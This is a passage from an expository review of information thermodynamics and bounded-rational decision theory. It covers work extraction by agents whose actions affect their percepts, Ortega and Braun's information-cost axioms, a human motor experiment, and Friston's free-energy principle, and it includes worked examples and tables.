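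The selected agent has to make up this loss later. Copying 100 symbols takes at least 100 kT ln 2 of work. A perfect golden mean extractor gains one third of kT ln 2 per symbol, so it needs 300 new symbols to recover the work used for each copy, not counting any work the candidates extract during training. There can be very many candidates, because the number of possible transition patterns grows faster than exponentially with the number of memory states.

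The work formula also has no term for building the candidates, comparing their results or controlling the energy levels.

As with Daimer and Still's engines, an agent in a changing environment may never recover the energy it spends this way. A memoryless extractor that gains 0.057 kT per symbol might then extract more net work than one that has to keep learning how to gain 0.231 kT.

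## Agents whose actions change what they observe

Where a bacterium swims affects which concentrations it senses next, whereas a device that moves along a tape never meets the symbols it leaves behind. In *The Work Capacity of Channels with Memory*, since revised and renamed *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) calculated how much energy an agent can gain when its actions affect its observations. Their main result is that, to gain the most energy, an agent must sometimes forget what it has just done, even though remembering would help it predict.

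### The percept-action loop

In each round t, the agent sends the environment an action A_t, and the environment returns a percept S_t. Actions and percepts are symbols from the same finite set, such as 0 and 1. The agent and the environment are both channels with memory. A channel is a rule that gives the probability of each output for given inputs, and its memory is a finite set of internal states through which earlier rounds influence later ones. The agent's last percept and its memory state M determine the probabilities of its next action and memory state. The environment follows the same kind of rule, with actions as inputs and percepts as outputs.

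As on the tape, a physical system such as a one-particle box carries each symbol. The agent receives the box that carries the percept and turns it into the box that carries its next action. The most work it can extract in doing so is kT ln 2 times the rise in the joint entropy, in bits, of the symbol and the memory:

W ≤ kT ln 2 [H(A_{t+1}, M_{t+1}) − H(S_t, M_t)].

Over many rounds, the memory's own entropy cancels out. The average work per round, called the work rate, is then

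⟨H(A_t|M_t) − H(S_t|M_t)⟩

in units of kT ln 2, where the angle brackets mean an average over rounds. M_t is the memory after the agent has chosen its action and before the percept arrives. The agent therefore gains most when its memory reveals little about the action it has just taken and a lot about the percept it is about to receive.

Work capacity is the highest work rate that agents with finite memory can reach or approach in a given environment. It is never negative, because an agent can always send each percept back unchanged, which takes no work. With two symbols, it cannot exceed kT ln 2 per round. An environment that returns every action unchanged has a work capacity of zero, because the agent knows as much about the percept as it did about the action. If the environment also supplies a measurement of the symbol, the capacity is kT times the largest possible mutual information,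 in nats, between the measurement and the symbol. This matches the general limit on the extra work a measurement allows.

### When actions have no effect on percepts

To say how well an agent predicts, Fiderer and colleagues define the predictive gap. This is the information about the next percept that the whole past of actions and percepts contains but the agent's memory lacks:

I[past actions and percepts; S_t | M_t].

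The gap measures how much information from the past the agent has failed to remember that would help it predict its next observation. The past includes the action the agent has just taken. A maximally predictive agent has the smallest average gap possible for its number of memory states. An agent that receives fair coin tosses is uncertain about the next toss, but its gap is zero because nothing in the past would help it predict the result.

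If actions have no effect on percepts, the work rate becomes

⟨H(A_t|M_t)⟩ − h − average predictive gap,

where h is the entropy rate of the percepts. The agent cannot change h, so it can only raise the first term or reduce the gap. In this setting, the two aims never conflict. Take any agent and replace its actions with fair random choices that it does not record, while leaving its memory updates as they were. The percepts stay the same, so the agent predicts as well as before, and its action entropy is now as high as possible.

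The agents with the highest work rate for their memory size are therefore exactly those that predict as well as that memory allows and randomise their actions without remembering them (Theorem 2 of the revised paper). The theorem extends Boyd and colleagues' result about fully predictive extractors to agents with too little memory to predict fully, and to percepts whose statistics change over time.

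### An environment in which remembering loses work

In some environments, no agent with the highest possible work rate is maximally predictive (Theorem 3). The proof uses an environment without memory, in which action 0 always produces percept 0 and action 1 produces percept 0 or 1 with equal probability.

Suppose the agent chooses action 0 with probability p, independently in each round, and keeps no record. Percept 1 then occurs with probability (1 − p)/2. If h(x) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability x, the work rate is

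h(p) − h((1 − p)/2).

The agent's gain per round is highest at p = 1/√2, or about 0.707, where it equals ½ log₂(3/4 + 1/√2), or about 0.272. This is also the environment's work capacity, so no memory, however large, would let the agent gain more. In units of kT, the gain is 0.188 per round.

The table compares this agent with others in the same environment. Entropies are in bits, and work is in units of kT ln 2 per round.

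| How the agent acts | Uncertainty about its action | Uncertainty about the percept | Work rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 or 1 with equal probability, and forgets | 1 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 0 or 1 with equal probability, and remembers | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 with probability 0.707, and forgets | 0.872 | 0.601 | 0.272 |
| 0 with probability 0.707, and remembers | 0 | 0.293 | −0.293 |

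Remembering the action helps the agent predict. For the agent in the last two rows, it cuts the uncertainty about the percept by 0.308 bits. But it also removes all 0.872 bits of uncertainty about the action, and the agent goes from gaining work to losing it.

The physical reason is that an agent gains work by making its outgoing symbol random. To remember the result, it needs a record, and making and later clearing that record takes at least as much work as the randomness yielded. The record can repay some of this work by making the next percept more predictable. In an environment without memory it can never repay more than all of it, because the record contains information about the percept only through the action. The agent's loss from remembering is

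kT ln 2 (I[A_t; M_t] − I[S_t; M_t]),

which has the same form as Still and colleagues' nostalgia, with the agent's own action in place of the signal's present value.

A maximally predictive agent cannot avoid the loss in this environment. The two actions lead to different percept probabilities, so any uncertainty about which action the agent took makes its predictions worse. Its memory must therefore always determine its action, which makes the first term of the work rate zero, and the agent cannot gain work. Agents that choose each action with equal probability and forget gain 0.189, which is also below the capacity. Both design rules therefore fail here, however much memory the agent has, although together they give the highest work rate without feedback.

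### The golden mean process with feedback

The golden mean process can include feedback from the agent's actions, with strength r between 0 and 1. The percept after a 1 is still always 0. After a 0, the next percept equals the agent's latest action with probability (1 + r)/2. Setting r = 0 gives the ordinary golden mean process, while at r = 1 the agent fully controls the percept that follows a 0.

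Fiderer and colleagues derived the best work rate of maximally predictive agents for every r, and two memory states are enough to reach it. At r = 0, it is 1/3, as for the tape extractor that remembers the last symbol. For r between 0 and 1 it is

(ρ − h(ρ))/(1 + ρ), with ρ = (1 + r)/2.

At r = 1 it is the base-2 logarithm of the golden mean, or 0.694.

The table uses the general formula for the work rate to compare these agents with two simpler kinds. The agent in the third column remembers the last percept, as the tape extractor does. It chooses each action at random with equal probability, then forgets it. Work is in units of kT ln 2 per round.

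| Feedback strength r | Best agent without memory | Remembers the last percept, acts at random | Best maximally predictive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The slightest feedback turns the best maximally predictive agent's gain of a third of kT ln 2 per round into a loss of about the same size. After a percept of 0, the agent's action now affects what comes next, so its memory must determine that action exactly. It always chooses action 1 after a 0, which makes a 1 more likely to follow. After a 1, a 0 follows whatever the agent does, so it can choose at random and gain kT ln 2. At r = 0.5, it gains kT ln 2 in 43 per cent of rounds and loses 0.81 kT ln 2 in the rest.

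This sudden drop depends on how strictly the theorem defines maximal prediction. At r = 0.01, the agent in the third column has a predictive gap of only about 0.00005 bits, so by any ordinary standard it predicts almost perfectly, and it does very well. To close the remaining gap, an agent must record actions that have almost no effect on the percepts, and recording them causes the loss.

At r = 1, the conflict disappears even though feedback is at its strongest. The best agent's memory records only whether the next percept will be 0 or 1. The next percept can be 0 either because the agent chose action 0 or because the previous percept was 1, after which this agent always chooses action 1. The agent does not need to remember which of these happened, so it can predict perfectly and still be uncertain about its own action. Just below r = 1, the two cases give slightly different probabilities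 of a 0, so a maximally predictive agent has to distinguish them, and its work rate drops to about 0.5.

For strengths between 0 and 1, Fiderer and colleagues searched numerically for the best agents of any kind, starting from 1,000 random settings each time. Agents with three or four memory states gained no more than those with two. The best agents always had a smaller predictive gap than agents without memory, but a larger one than maximally predictive agents. The gap jumped near r = 0.71 because a different memory design became the best.

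The conflict does not depend on the numerical search, which can miss the true optimum. The values in the table's third column are already better than those in the fourth at r = 0.01 and r = 0.5. At r = 0.9, an agent with the design that is best for r = 1 gains 0.48, while the best maximally predictive agent gains 0.34.

### How far the result reaches

Theorem 3 shows that feedback can cause a conflict between prediction and work, but not that it always does. In the golden mean examples, an agent that remembers the last percept gains more than any agent without memory can, at every feedback strength, though it does better to forget part of its own behaviour. The theorem therefore counts against the claim that the most efficient agent predicts as well as possible, but not against the weaker claim that efficient agents benefit from some prediction. However, even the weaker claim fails in the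 environment used to prove the theorem, where an agent with no memory reaches the full capacity.

Like the limits for information engines and tape devices, the work rate is an ideal that leaves out the energy needed to learn the environment's rules. The differences between agents are also small. At r = 0.01, the two memory-based agents in the table differ by two thirds of kT ln 2 (0.46 kT) per round, about 2 per cent of the energy from one molecule of ATP. Fiderer and colleagues suggest that some animal behaviour that looks like poor prediction may save energy by discarding information about past actions. They call this speculative and do not test it on any organism.

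The environment must supply the work the agent gains. In an environment without memory, the agent can in principle recover all the work the environment uses to turn actions into percepts. Whether this is possible in every environment with memory is an open question.

The agents also have no goals other than gaining work or predicting. A foraging animal cannot randomise its movements just because random movements yield more work. Fiderer and colleagues propose two ways to include other goals, but leave both for later research. One is to represent rewards as highly predictable percepts, so that an agent seeking work would also seek rewards. The other is to specify the agent's behaviour in advance and look for the memory that produces it using the least energy.

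### Agents that must follow a given strategy

Thompson, Riechers and colleagues studied a problem of this second kind in *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies* (2025). At each step, an interrogator sends the agent a question, and the agent must answer before the next question arrives. A strategy gives the probability of each answer for every possible history of questions and answers. The agent writes its answers on a random tape. It must leave the questions unchanged, so it cannot use them as fuel.

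For two possible answers, the least work per step is

kT ln 2 [1 + I(Z; M) − H(Y|X)],

where X is the question, Y is the answer, Z is the two together, and M is the memory after the agent has answered. The strategy and the statistics of the questions determine every term except the mutual information. The most efficient agent therefore remembers as little as possible about the exchange that has just ended, while still keeping everything that later answers require. For a classical agent, the best memory consists of the strategy's causal states, with future answers in place of future symbols. An extractor on a tape can store extra information without long-run loss, but this agent can't.

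Even the best classical memory wastes some work. The waste is kT ln 2 times the difference between the information the memory holds about the last exchange and the information it holds about the next one. This difference again has the form of nostalgia. The waste arises because the agent must answer each question before seeing the next. If it could collect many questions and answer them together, the waste per question would approach zero.

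Thompson and colleagues give an example in which the interrogator picks one of two yes-or-no questions at random at each step. If the same question comes twice in a row, the two answers must agree. Otherwise the second answer must be random. A classical agent has to remember the last question and its answer, which takes 2 bits. Only half a bit of this concerns the next exchange, because the question changes half the time. The agent uses at least 2 kT ln 2 of work per step, of which 1.5 kT ln 2 is wasted and the rest becomes free energy in the pattern of answers on the tape.

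The half bit of predictive information in this example is about the agent's own next answer, not its surroundings. The questions are random, so the memory contains no information about which will come next. Thompson and colleagues assume throughout that past exchanges contain no information about future questions, which also rules out the feedback that Fiderer and colleagues study. Under these conditions, saving energy favours a memory that holds no more information than the task needs.

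A quantum agent can waste less energy than a classical one, even when the questions and answers are classical. Suppose one history ends with a "yes" to the first question and another with a "yes" to the second. No series of further questions could reveal with certainty which history had occurred. A classical memory must still store the two histories as fully distinct states, whereas a quantum memory can use overlapping states. In the example, one qubit replaces the four classical memory states, and the work per step falls from 2 kT ln 2 to kT ln 2. Grimsmo's quantum saving, by contrast, required quantum correlations between the system and its environment.

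Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex*, found pairs of strategies in which the first takes more memory to follow than the second if the agent is classical, but less if it is quantum. They also derived a lower bound on the memory that any agent needs for a given strategy, but their results don't cover the energy needed to run that memory.

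## Ortega and Braun: decisions with an information cost

In the theory of bounded rationality, the cost of information can be time or effort, not only work or heat as in the results on memories, engines and percept-action loops. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope choosing an escape route from a predator. If the antelope considered every route, the predator would catch it first, so it has to weigh a better choice against the time and effort of finding one. Ortega and Braun derive a formula for this trade-off.

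### The axioms

In this theory, making a decision means ruling out options. Suppose a decision-maker has narrowed the possibilities down to a set B and then narrows them further, to those that are also in a set A. Ortega and Braun's three axioms concern the cost of this step:

- The cost depends only on p(A|B), the probability of A given B.
- Costs add up, so narrowing the possibilities in two steps costs the same as doing it in one.
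- The less probable A is, the higher the cost.

The unit of cost can be dollars, time or any other measure of effort.

These axioms force the cost to be logarithmic. The probabilities of successive steps multiply while their costs add, so the cost function f must satisfy f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). For example, going from eight equally likely options to one takes three halvings, so f(1/8) must be three times f(1/2). Only a logarithm satisfies this for all probabilities and also rises steadily as the probability falls:

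f(p) = −(1/β) ln p.

Here β is the resource parameter, not the 1/kT of physics, and the axioms do not determine its value.

The axioms do not mention utility either. Ortega and Braun introduce it by giving each option x a "cost potential", a level from which they calculate costs as differences, and assuming that a gain in utility U(x) lowers the option's potential by the same amount. The decision-maker starts with default probabilities p₀(x), called the prior policy, and ends with probabilities p(x) that maximise

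Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) D(p‖p₀).

The first term is the expected utility, and the second is the information cost in units of utility. The solution is

p(x) = p₀(x) exp[βU(x)] / Z, with Z = Σ p₀(x) exp[βU(x)],

and the net value it achieves is (1/β) ln Z.

As β grows without limit, the penalty for using information vanishes and the decision-maker always picks the best option. When β approaches zero, the penalty is too large to justify using information, so the decision-maker keeps to the prior policy. Ortega and Braun also use negative values of β for beliefs about events outside the decision-maker's control. A large negative β describes a pessimist who expects the worst outcome. The thesis *Decision-Making under Bounded Rationality and Model Uncertainty* reports that risk-sensitive and ambiguity-sensitive models from the same family could explain people's choices in three experiments.

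### Two actions

Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and the prior policy chooses them with equal probability. At β = 2, the decision-maker chooses the better action with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.881, so the expected value is also 0.881. The relative entropy to the prior is 0.328 nats. Dividing by β gives an information cost of 0.164, and subtracting this from the expected value leaves a net value of 0.717. Always choosing the better action would have an information cost of (ln 2)/2, or 0.347, and a net value of 0.653. Following the prior without deliberating would have no information cost and a net value of 0.5.

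| β | Probability of the better action | Information used (nats) | Information cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.164 | 0.717 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.653 | 0.131 | 0.863 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.693 | 0.069 | 0.931 |

The information used rises with β but cannot exceed ln 2 nats, because there are only two options. The total cost therefore rises at first, then falls as the cost per nat decreases.

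An old objection to such theories is that weighing utility against the cost of thinking is a harder problem than finding the best action, so a decision-maker with limited resources could not solve it. Ortega and Braun reply that the decision-maker does not have to solve it. It can search at random until its resources run out, and an observer can then describe its choices with a value of β. Grau-Moya, Krüger and Braun (2017) describe a suitable procedure in *Non-Equilibrium Relations for Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments*. In the two-action example, the decision-maker draws an action from the prior policy. It always accepts the better action, accepts the worse one with probability e⁻², or 0.135, and otherwise draws again. It ends up choosing the better action with probability 0.881 and takes 1.76 draws on average.

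Ortega and Braun interpret β as a number of samples. A decision-maker that draws three times and keeps the best result would choose the better action with probability 0.875, almost the same as at β = 2. So two procedures can produce nearly the same choices, and therefore have nearly the same information cost, even though one takes 70 per cent more draws.

### The value of a predictive cue

Nothing in the axioms requires a decision-maker to predict. Prediction becomes useful when the decision-maker faces varying situations and can choose its prior policy to suit them. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, analysed this case. Let W be the situation, A the action, and p(a|w) the policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the decision-maker starts from the same prior policy q every time,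 its mean information cost is

(1/β) [I(W;A) + D(p̄‖q)],

where p̄ is the policy averaged over situations. With the policy held fixed, only the second term depends on the prior, and it is zero when q equals p̄. The best prior is therefore the average policy, and the mean cost is then I(W;A)/β. To use this prior, the decision-maker must have defaults that match how often each situation occurs, which is already a simple form of prediction.

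A short derivation from the theory gives the value of a more specific prediction. Suppose a cue C about the coming situation arrives early enough for the decision-maker to adjust its prior policy, and has no other influence on the action. The best prior after each cue is the policy averaged over the situations that may follow that cue. The mean cost becomes I(W;A|C)/β, where I(W;A|C) is the information the action carries about the situation beyond what the cue already gives. Since the cue affects the action only through the situation, I(W;A|C) equals I(W;A) − I(A;C). The cue therefore lowers the mean cost by

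I(A;C)/β.

For example, suppose two situations are equally likely, a different action is worth 1 in each, and β is still 2. Without a cue, the best prior gives both actions equal probability, and the information cost is again 0.164. A cue that predicts the coming situation correctly nine times in ten carries 0.368 nats of information about the situation and 0.199 nats about the action. It reduces the information cost by 0.100, to 0.064, and raises the net value from 0.717 to 0.817.

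Information about the situation is useful only if it bears on which action to take. A cue that distinguishes two situations calling for the same response saves nothing, just as Still's engines gain nothing from information they cannot turn into work. The saving also depends on β. It is zero at β = 0, where the policy does not depend on the situation, and approaches zero at high β, where the information cost is almost zero. With the 90 per cent cue and the best cue-free policy for each β, the saving is 0.07 at β = 1, 0.10 at β = 2 and 0.04 at β = 10.

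This saving assumes that reading the cue and adjusting the prior carry no penalty. The adjustment takes I(A;C) nats on average, relative to the average policy. If each of those nats also carried a penalty of 1/β, the adjustment would exactly cancel the saving. Prediction therefore helps in this theory only if preparing for a situation carries a smaller penalty than deliberating once it has arrived. That is plausible for an antelope that can learn the escape routes while no predator is near, but it is an assumption about the antelope's circumstances that the axioms do not imply.

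If preparation has no cost and the decision-maker can also change its policy, its best strategy may be to ignore the situation. At β = 2, the best strategy with the 90 per cent cue is to act on the cue every time. This is right 90 per cent of the time and has no further information cost, so the net value is 0.9 instead of 0.817.

Gottwald and Braun also considered a decision-maker that does not know how often each situation occurs and has to learn it from past cases. They proved that it finds its best prior policy by using Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about those frequencies, then averaging its policy over the situations it expects. In a simulation with 20 situations, some more common than others, and 20 actions, a decision-maker with a prior suited to the frequencies needed less information to reach a given expected utility than one with a uniform prior. A decision-maker that had to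 learn the frequencies approached the first one's performance as it saw more past cases. With 2 bits available per decision, Bayesian learning gave higher average utility than assuming the frequencies that made the past cases most probable.

The proof averages utility over all the data sets the decision-maker might see, and assumes that the decision-maker starts with the right probabilities for the possible frequencies. It does not count the resources needed to store past cases or calculate the update.

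### When the environment changes first

In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments*, Grau-Moya and Braun (2013) point out that the original theory assumes the environment stays the same while the decision-maker computes. If it changes, the policy suits the old environment. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2017) work out the resulting loss for changes that the decision-maker can neither foresee nor influence.

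In their simplest model, the decision-maker has adapted fully to the old utilities when new ones replace them, and it must act once before it can adapt again. The loss, which they call dissipated utility, is

(1/β) D(p_old‖p_new),

where p_old and p_new are the best policies before and after the change. In the two-action example, suppose both actions are worth 0 at first and one of them suddenly becomes worth 1. The old policy gains 0.5 on average, compared with a best possible net value of 0.717, so the loss is 0.217. If the value rises in two equal steps and the decision-maker adapts between them, the total loss is 0.101. With ten steps it is 0.019, and it vanishes as the steps become infinitely small.

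The changes need to be small here, since longer gaps between changes of the same size would not reduce the loss per change. The same was true of the two-state system that followed a slowly switching signal.

Grau-Moya and colleagues attribute the loss to the decision-maker's inability to anticipate changes, but they do not calculate how much a given amount of predictive information would save. Still and colleagues could express waste as mutual information because their signal was random. The utilities in the 2017 paper follow a fixed sequence, so mutual information is not defined for them. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that making the utilities random would allow the 2012 result to complement theirs.

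Grau-Moya and colleagues also let the decision-maker deliberate before acting, but with limited time. The loss is then 1/β times the relative entropy of the policy reached when time runs out with respect to the best policy. In a simulated task, the decision-maker had to pick the brightest of eight lights after a limited number of random draws. The loss was greatest when β was high and draws were few, because the best policy at high β chooses precisely, and a few draws are not enough to reach that precision. They propose testing this on people by comparing choices made with and without time pressure.

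### The link to energy

Ortega and Braun introduce their theory with a physical argument that reverses the expansion in Szilard's engine. A piston slowly pushes a single gas molecule into a fraction p of its box, which fixes −ln p nats of information and takes −kT ln p of work.

Ortega and Braun extend the argument to a coin (heads or tails), a door (open or closed) and a train (facing north or south). Setting any of these to a chosen state fixes −log p bits, and they claim that the work is also proportional to −log p. Each device has its own conversion factor between information and energy. They rank these factors from smallest to largest as molecule, coin, door and train, but do not measure them.

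The extension works less well than the original argument. Turning a train round takes roughly the same energy regardless of how likely it was to face the wrong way. Suppose the train needs to face north, already does so with probability p, and is turned by an operator only when necessary. The average energy is then proportional to 1 − p. When p falls from 1/2 to 1/4, −log p doubles, but the average energy rises by only half. The logarithm comes from the thermodynamics of a gas at constant temperature, and using a larger conversion factor does not make it apply to a train.

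Even for the molecule, β can be read as an inverse temperature only once someone specifies how many joules a unit of utility represents. If the decision-maker in the two-action example processed information at the thermodynamic minimum of kT per nat, β = 2 would mean that the better action yielded only 2 kT more than the other. Animals and people usually make decisions involving much more energy. If the better action yielded an extra 20 kT, about the energy of one ATP molecule, a decision-maker at the thermodynamic minimum would choose the worse action about once in 500 million decisions. People's mistakes must therefore have some other cause, or their information processing must use far more energy than this minimum.

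Ortega and Braun's β also differs from 1/kT in how researchers determine it. A physicist can measure temperature with a thermometer, but β has to come from a model of the search or from the agent's choices. Researchers can infer only the product of β and utility from choices, because doubling every utility and halving β would leave behaviour unchanged. In decisions with several stages, Ortega and Braun let β differ between stages, although the agent's physical temperature need not change. They count their theory's connection to physical energy use as an advantage, but leave its relation to algorithms' time and memory requirements to future work.

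### Elementary computations

Gottwald and Braun (2019) treat the information cost more generally, without relying on a physical device. They define an elementary computation as a transfer of probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. Moving from an even choice between two actions to probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119 is one such transfer. If the prior policy is uneven, they compare options by each one's probability divided by its prior probability. Any measure that increases with every elementary computation qualifies as a cost function.

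Relative entropy is one of many cost functions that meet this condition, and they can rank the same probability distributions differently. This can happen with (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), for example, because no series of elementary computations leads from either one to the other. Gottwald and Braun proved that relative entropy is the only cost function, up to a constant factor, for which dividing a decision into stages never changes the total cost. Ortega and Braun had assumed this additivity from the start.

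For a wide class of other cost functions, making a decision all at once has at least as high a cost as making it in stages. Gottwald and Braun therefore suggest that relative entropy may measure the part of the cost that no strategy can remove. For instance, finding one item in a sorted list of 1,024 takes about ten steps if each step rules out half of the remaining items, which matches the ten bits of information gained. Checking the items one by one takes about 500 steps on average. It is still unknown whether every reasonable cost function contains relative entropy as a minimum.

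They also proved that a decision-maker with this information cost uses more resources at a higher β, according to every cost function that fits their definition. So an experimenter can test whether more resources lead to more precise choices without knowing which resource is scarce. It could be energy, but Gottwald and Braun also mention time, comparisons, samples and data points.

### A test with human movements

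Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, tested the theory on ten people, who moved a robotic handle towards one of four overlapping targets 15 centimetres away. Once a target lit up, participants had to start moving within a time limit, and the movement had to take 300 milliseconds. The limit for starting was either 300 milliseconds or a stricter one set for each person, between 190 and 220 milliseconds.

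In some blocks all four targets were equally likely, while in others the leftmost or the rightmost target came up most often. The researchers told participants the odds and the time limit before each of the six 500-trial blocks. Utility was 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Schach and colleagues measured information as the mutual information between the target and the angle at which the movement ended.

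| Odds of the targets | Time limit | Mean reaction time (milliseconds) | Mean information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Strict | 154 | 1.42 |
| Equal | Loose | 202 | 1.56 |
| One more likely | Strict | 155 | 1.01 |
| One more likely | Loose | 189 | 1.09 |

With equal odds, the stricter limit reduced both the information and the hit rate, as the theory predicts. Schach and colleagues compared the hit rate with the best possible for the same amount of information, after allowing for each person's movement noise. Average efficiency was above 92 per cent with equal odds. It was lower when one target was more likely, perhaps because participants had not fully adapted to the new odds.

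The condition with uneven odds was the closest the experiment came to testing prediction. Participants used about 0.4 to 0.5 bits less information than with equal odds, while their hit rate did not change significantly. The theory predicts this if they adjusted their prior policy to the likely target. However, they would also have used less information if they had moved exactly as before, because there was less uncertainty about the target. Schach and colleagues ruled this out by showing that movements scattered less for frequent targets than for rare ones, so participants had changed their behaviour. The evidence for this change is moderate, with only ten participants and p-values of 0.037 and 0.024 for the two time limits.

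The researchers estimated β from each person's choices by finding the nearest points on the theory's curve of best performance. The estimates did not differ significantly between equal and uneven odds, so we cannot tell from the data whether participants kept β constant or aimed for the same hit rate.

The experiment did not measure energy, and its results show why bits are a poor substitute for a physical resource. Under the strict limit, participants used 1.42 bits with equal odds and 1.01 bits with uneven odds, but their mean reaction times were nearly identical, at 154 and 155 milliseconds. Schach and colleagues explain that the relation between information and a resource such as time depends on the odds of the targets. A saving in bits therefore cannot be converted into a saving in time at a fixed rate, and converting it into joules would require separately measuring the energy that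 the brain and muscles use.

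## Friston's free-energy principle: from persistence to prediction

Karl Friston's free-energy principle starts from the fact that organisms stay alive. Friston concludes that a living thing behaves as if it had a model of its surroundings and used the model to predict what it senses. Still and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for efficient systems, but Friston argues from different premises, which don't include a shortage of energy.

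### The argument from persistence

In its early form, Friston's argument has four steps:

1. An organism that persists stays within a limited set of states. For example, a fish stays in water, and a person's body temperature stays near 37 °C.
2. The organism's states therefore have low entropy. Entropy is the average of surprise, −ln p, so staying within these states amounts to keeping average surprise low.
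3. The organism cannot calculate its surprise directly. But variational free energy is never less than surprise, and it depends only on what the organism senses and on its internal states. By keeping free energy low, the organism limits its surprise.
4. The organism can lower free energy by changing its internal states, which brings its beliefs closer to those that follow from Bayes' rule. It can also act, so that what it senses matches its predictions.

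A persisting organism therefore looks as if it infers the causes of its sensations and acts according to a model. "Surprise" here means improbability, not a feeling, and it depends on the organism. Being out of water is very improbable for a fish but not for a cat.

The first two steps are nearly true by definition. The third is weaker because it shows only that lowering free energy is one way to limit surprise. A dry seed can stay within a narrow range of states for years because it has a hard coat and does very little.

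Later versions avoid this problem by reversing the question. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask what things must do if they exist, rather than what they must do in order to exist. Their answer is meant to cover anything with a suitable boundary, living or not.

### Variational free energy

Suppose an agent makes an observation o that could have several causes c. Its model gives each cause a prior probability p(c), and gives the observation a probability p(o|c) under each cause. The agent's belief q(c) is the probability it currently assigns to each cause. Variational free energy is

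F = Σ q(c) ln[q(c)/p(o,c)],

where p(o,c) is the joint probability of the observation and the cause. This F is a statistical quantity in nats, unlike the nonequilibrium free energy that physicists write with the same letter.

The joint probability equals p(c|o) p(o), where p(c|o) is the posterior, the probability of the cause once the agent has taken the observation into account. Substituting this gives

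F = −ln p(o) + D(q‖p(c|o)).

The first term is surprise. The second is a relative entropy, which is never negative, so F is never less than surprise. F equals surprise only when the agent's belief is the exact posterior.

The joint probability also equals p(o|c) p(c), which gives a different split:

F = D(q‖p(c)) + Σ q(c)[−ln p(o|c)].

The first term, complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The second, inaccuracy, measures how improbable the observation is under each cause, averaged over the belief.

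For example, suppose two causes, A and B, are equally likely beforehand, and the observation has probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. The observation's overall probability is 0.5, so its surprise is 0.693 nats. The table shows the free energy, in nats, of three beliefs the agent might hold after the observation.

| Belief in A | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Free energy | Excess over surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
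| 0.5 (the prior) | 0 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.223 |
| 0.8 (the exact posterior) | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 (certainty) | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 | 0.223 |

An agent that ignores the observation has zero complexity but explains the observation badly. An agent that becomes certain of A explains it best but moves too far from the prior. In this example, both mistakes give the same free energy.

Working out the surprise is easy with two causes, but with 30 independent yes-or-no causes the agent would have to add up more than a billion combinations. An approximate belief that treats each cause separately needs only 30 probabilities, and the agent can improve it step by step by lowering F. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use variational free energy for this reason.

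The agent in the example is explaining an observation it has already made. In Friston's theory, a "prediction" is what the agent expects to sense given its beliefs about the causes, and it can be about the present. A belief about a cause carries information about the future only if the cause lasts or the model describes how it will change.

### Action and the dark room

Changing a belief cannot reduce F below the surprise, but acting can reduce the surprise itself. Suppose the agent's model now gives A a prior probability of 0.9. The observation that is more likely under A then has a surprise of 0.301 nats, and the other observation has 1.347 nats. If the agent gets the second observation and acts to replace it with the first, it lowers its surprise by 1.046 nats. Friston calls this kind of perception and action active inference.

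To compare plans, an agent has to consider observations it has not yet made. In active inference, it compares their expected free energy. If the agent will update its beliefs exactly, the expected free energy of a plan is

G = ⟨−ln p(o)⟩ − I(c;o).

The first term is the average surprise of the observations the agent expects if it follows the plan, where p(o) gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. The second term is the mutual information between observations and their causes, which is how much the agent expects to learn. A plan can therefore have a low G because it leads to preferred observations, because it is informative, or for both reasons.

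Critics of the principle have objected that an agent minimising surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen. Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model, so a dark room is surprising to an animal that expects to eat and move about.

Suppose an animal's model gives probability 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. In the dark room it is certain to be hungry and learns nothing, so G is 2.303 nats. Outside, it has an even chance of finding food and will learn whether there is any. The average surprise there is 1.204 nats, and subtracting the expected information of 0.693 nats gives a G of 0.511 nats. The animal goes out because this is lower than G in the dark room.

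This answers the objection, but the answer depends mostly on the animal's preferences. If the two preference probabilities are swapped, G is 0.105 nats in the room and remains 0.511 nats outside, so the animal stays in the room. Friston needs suitable preferences to rule out the dark room, much as Still had to add a condition to rule out an engine that records nothing. Friston takes these preferences from the states in which that kind of organism is usually found. The principle therefore accounts for an animal's foraging only if the animal's model already assigns hunger a low probability.

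### Markov blankets and steady states

Later versions of the principle use the mathematics of systems that change partly at random. They need a way to separate a thing from its surroundings, and for this they use a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables that makes two other sets independent once its values are known. If μ stands for a thing's internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, then

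p(μ,η|b) = p(μ|b) p(η|b).

The blanket consists of sensory states, which internal states do not influence directly, and active states, which external states do not influence directly. In a bacterium, the sensory states might be those of the cell surface, and the active states those of the protein filaments beneath it.

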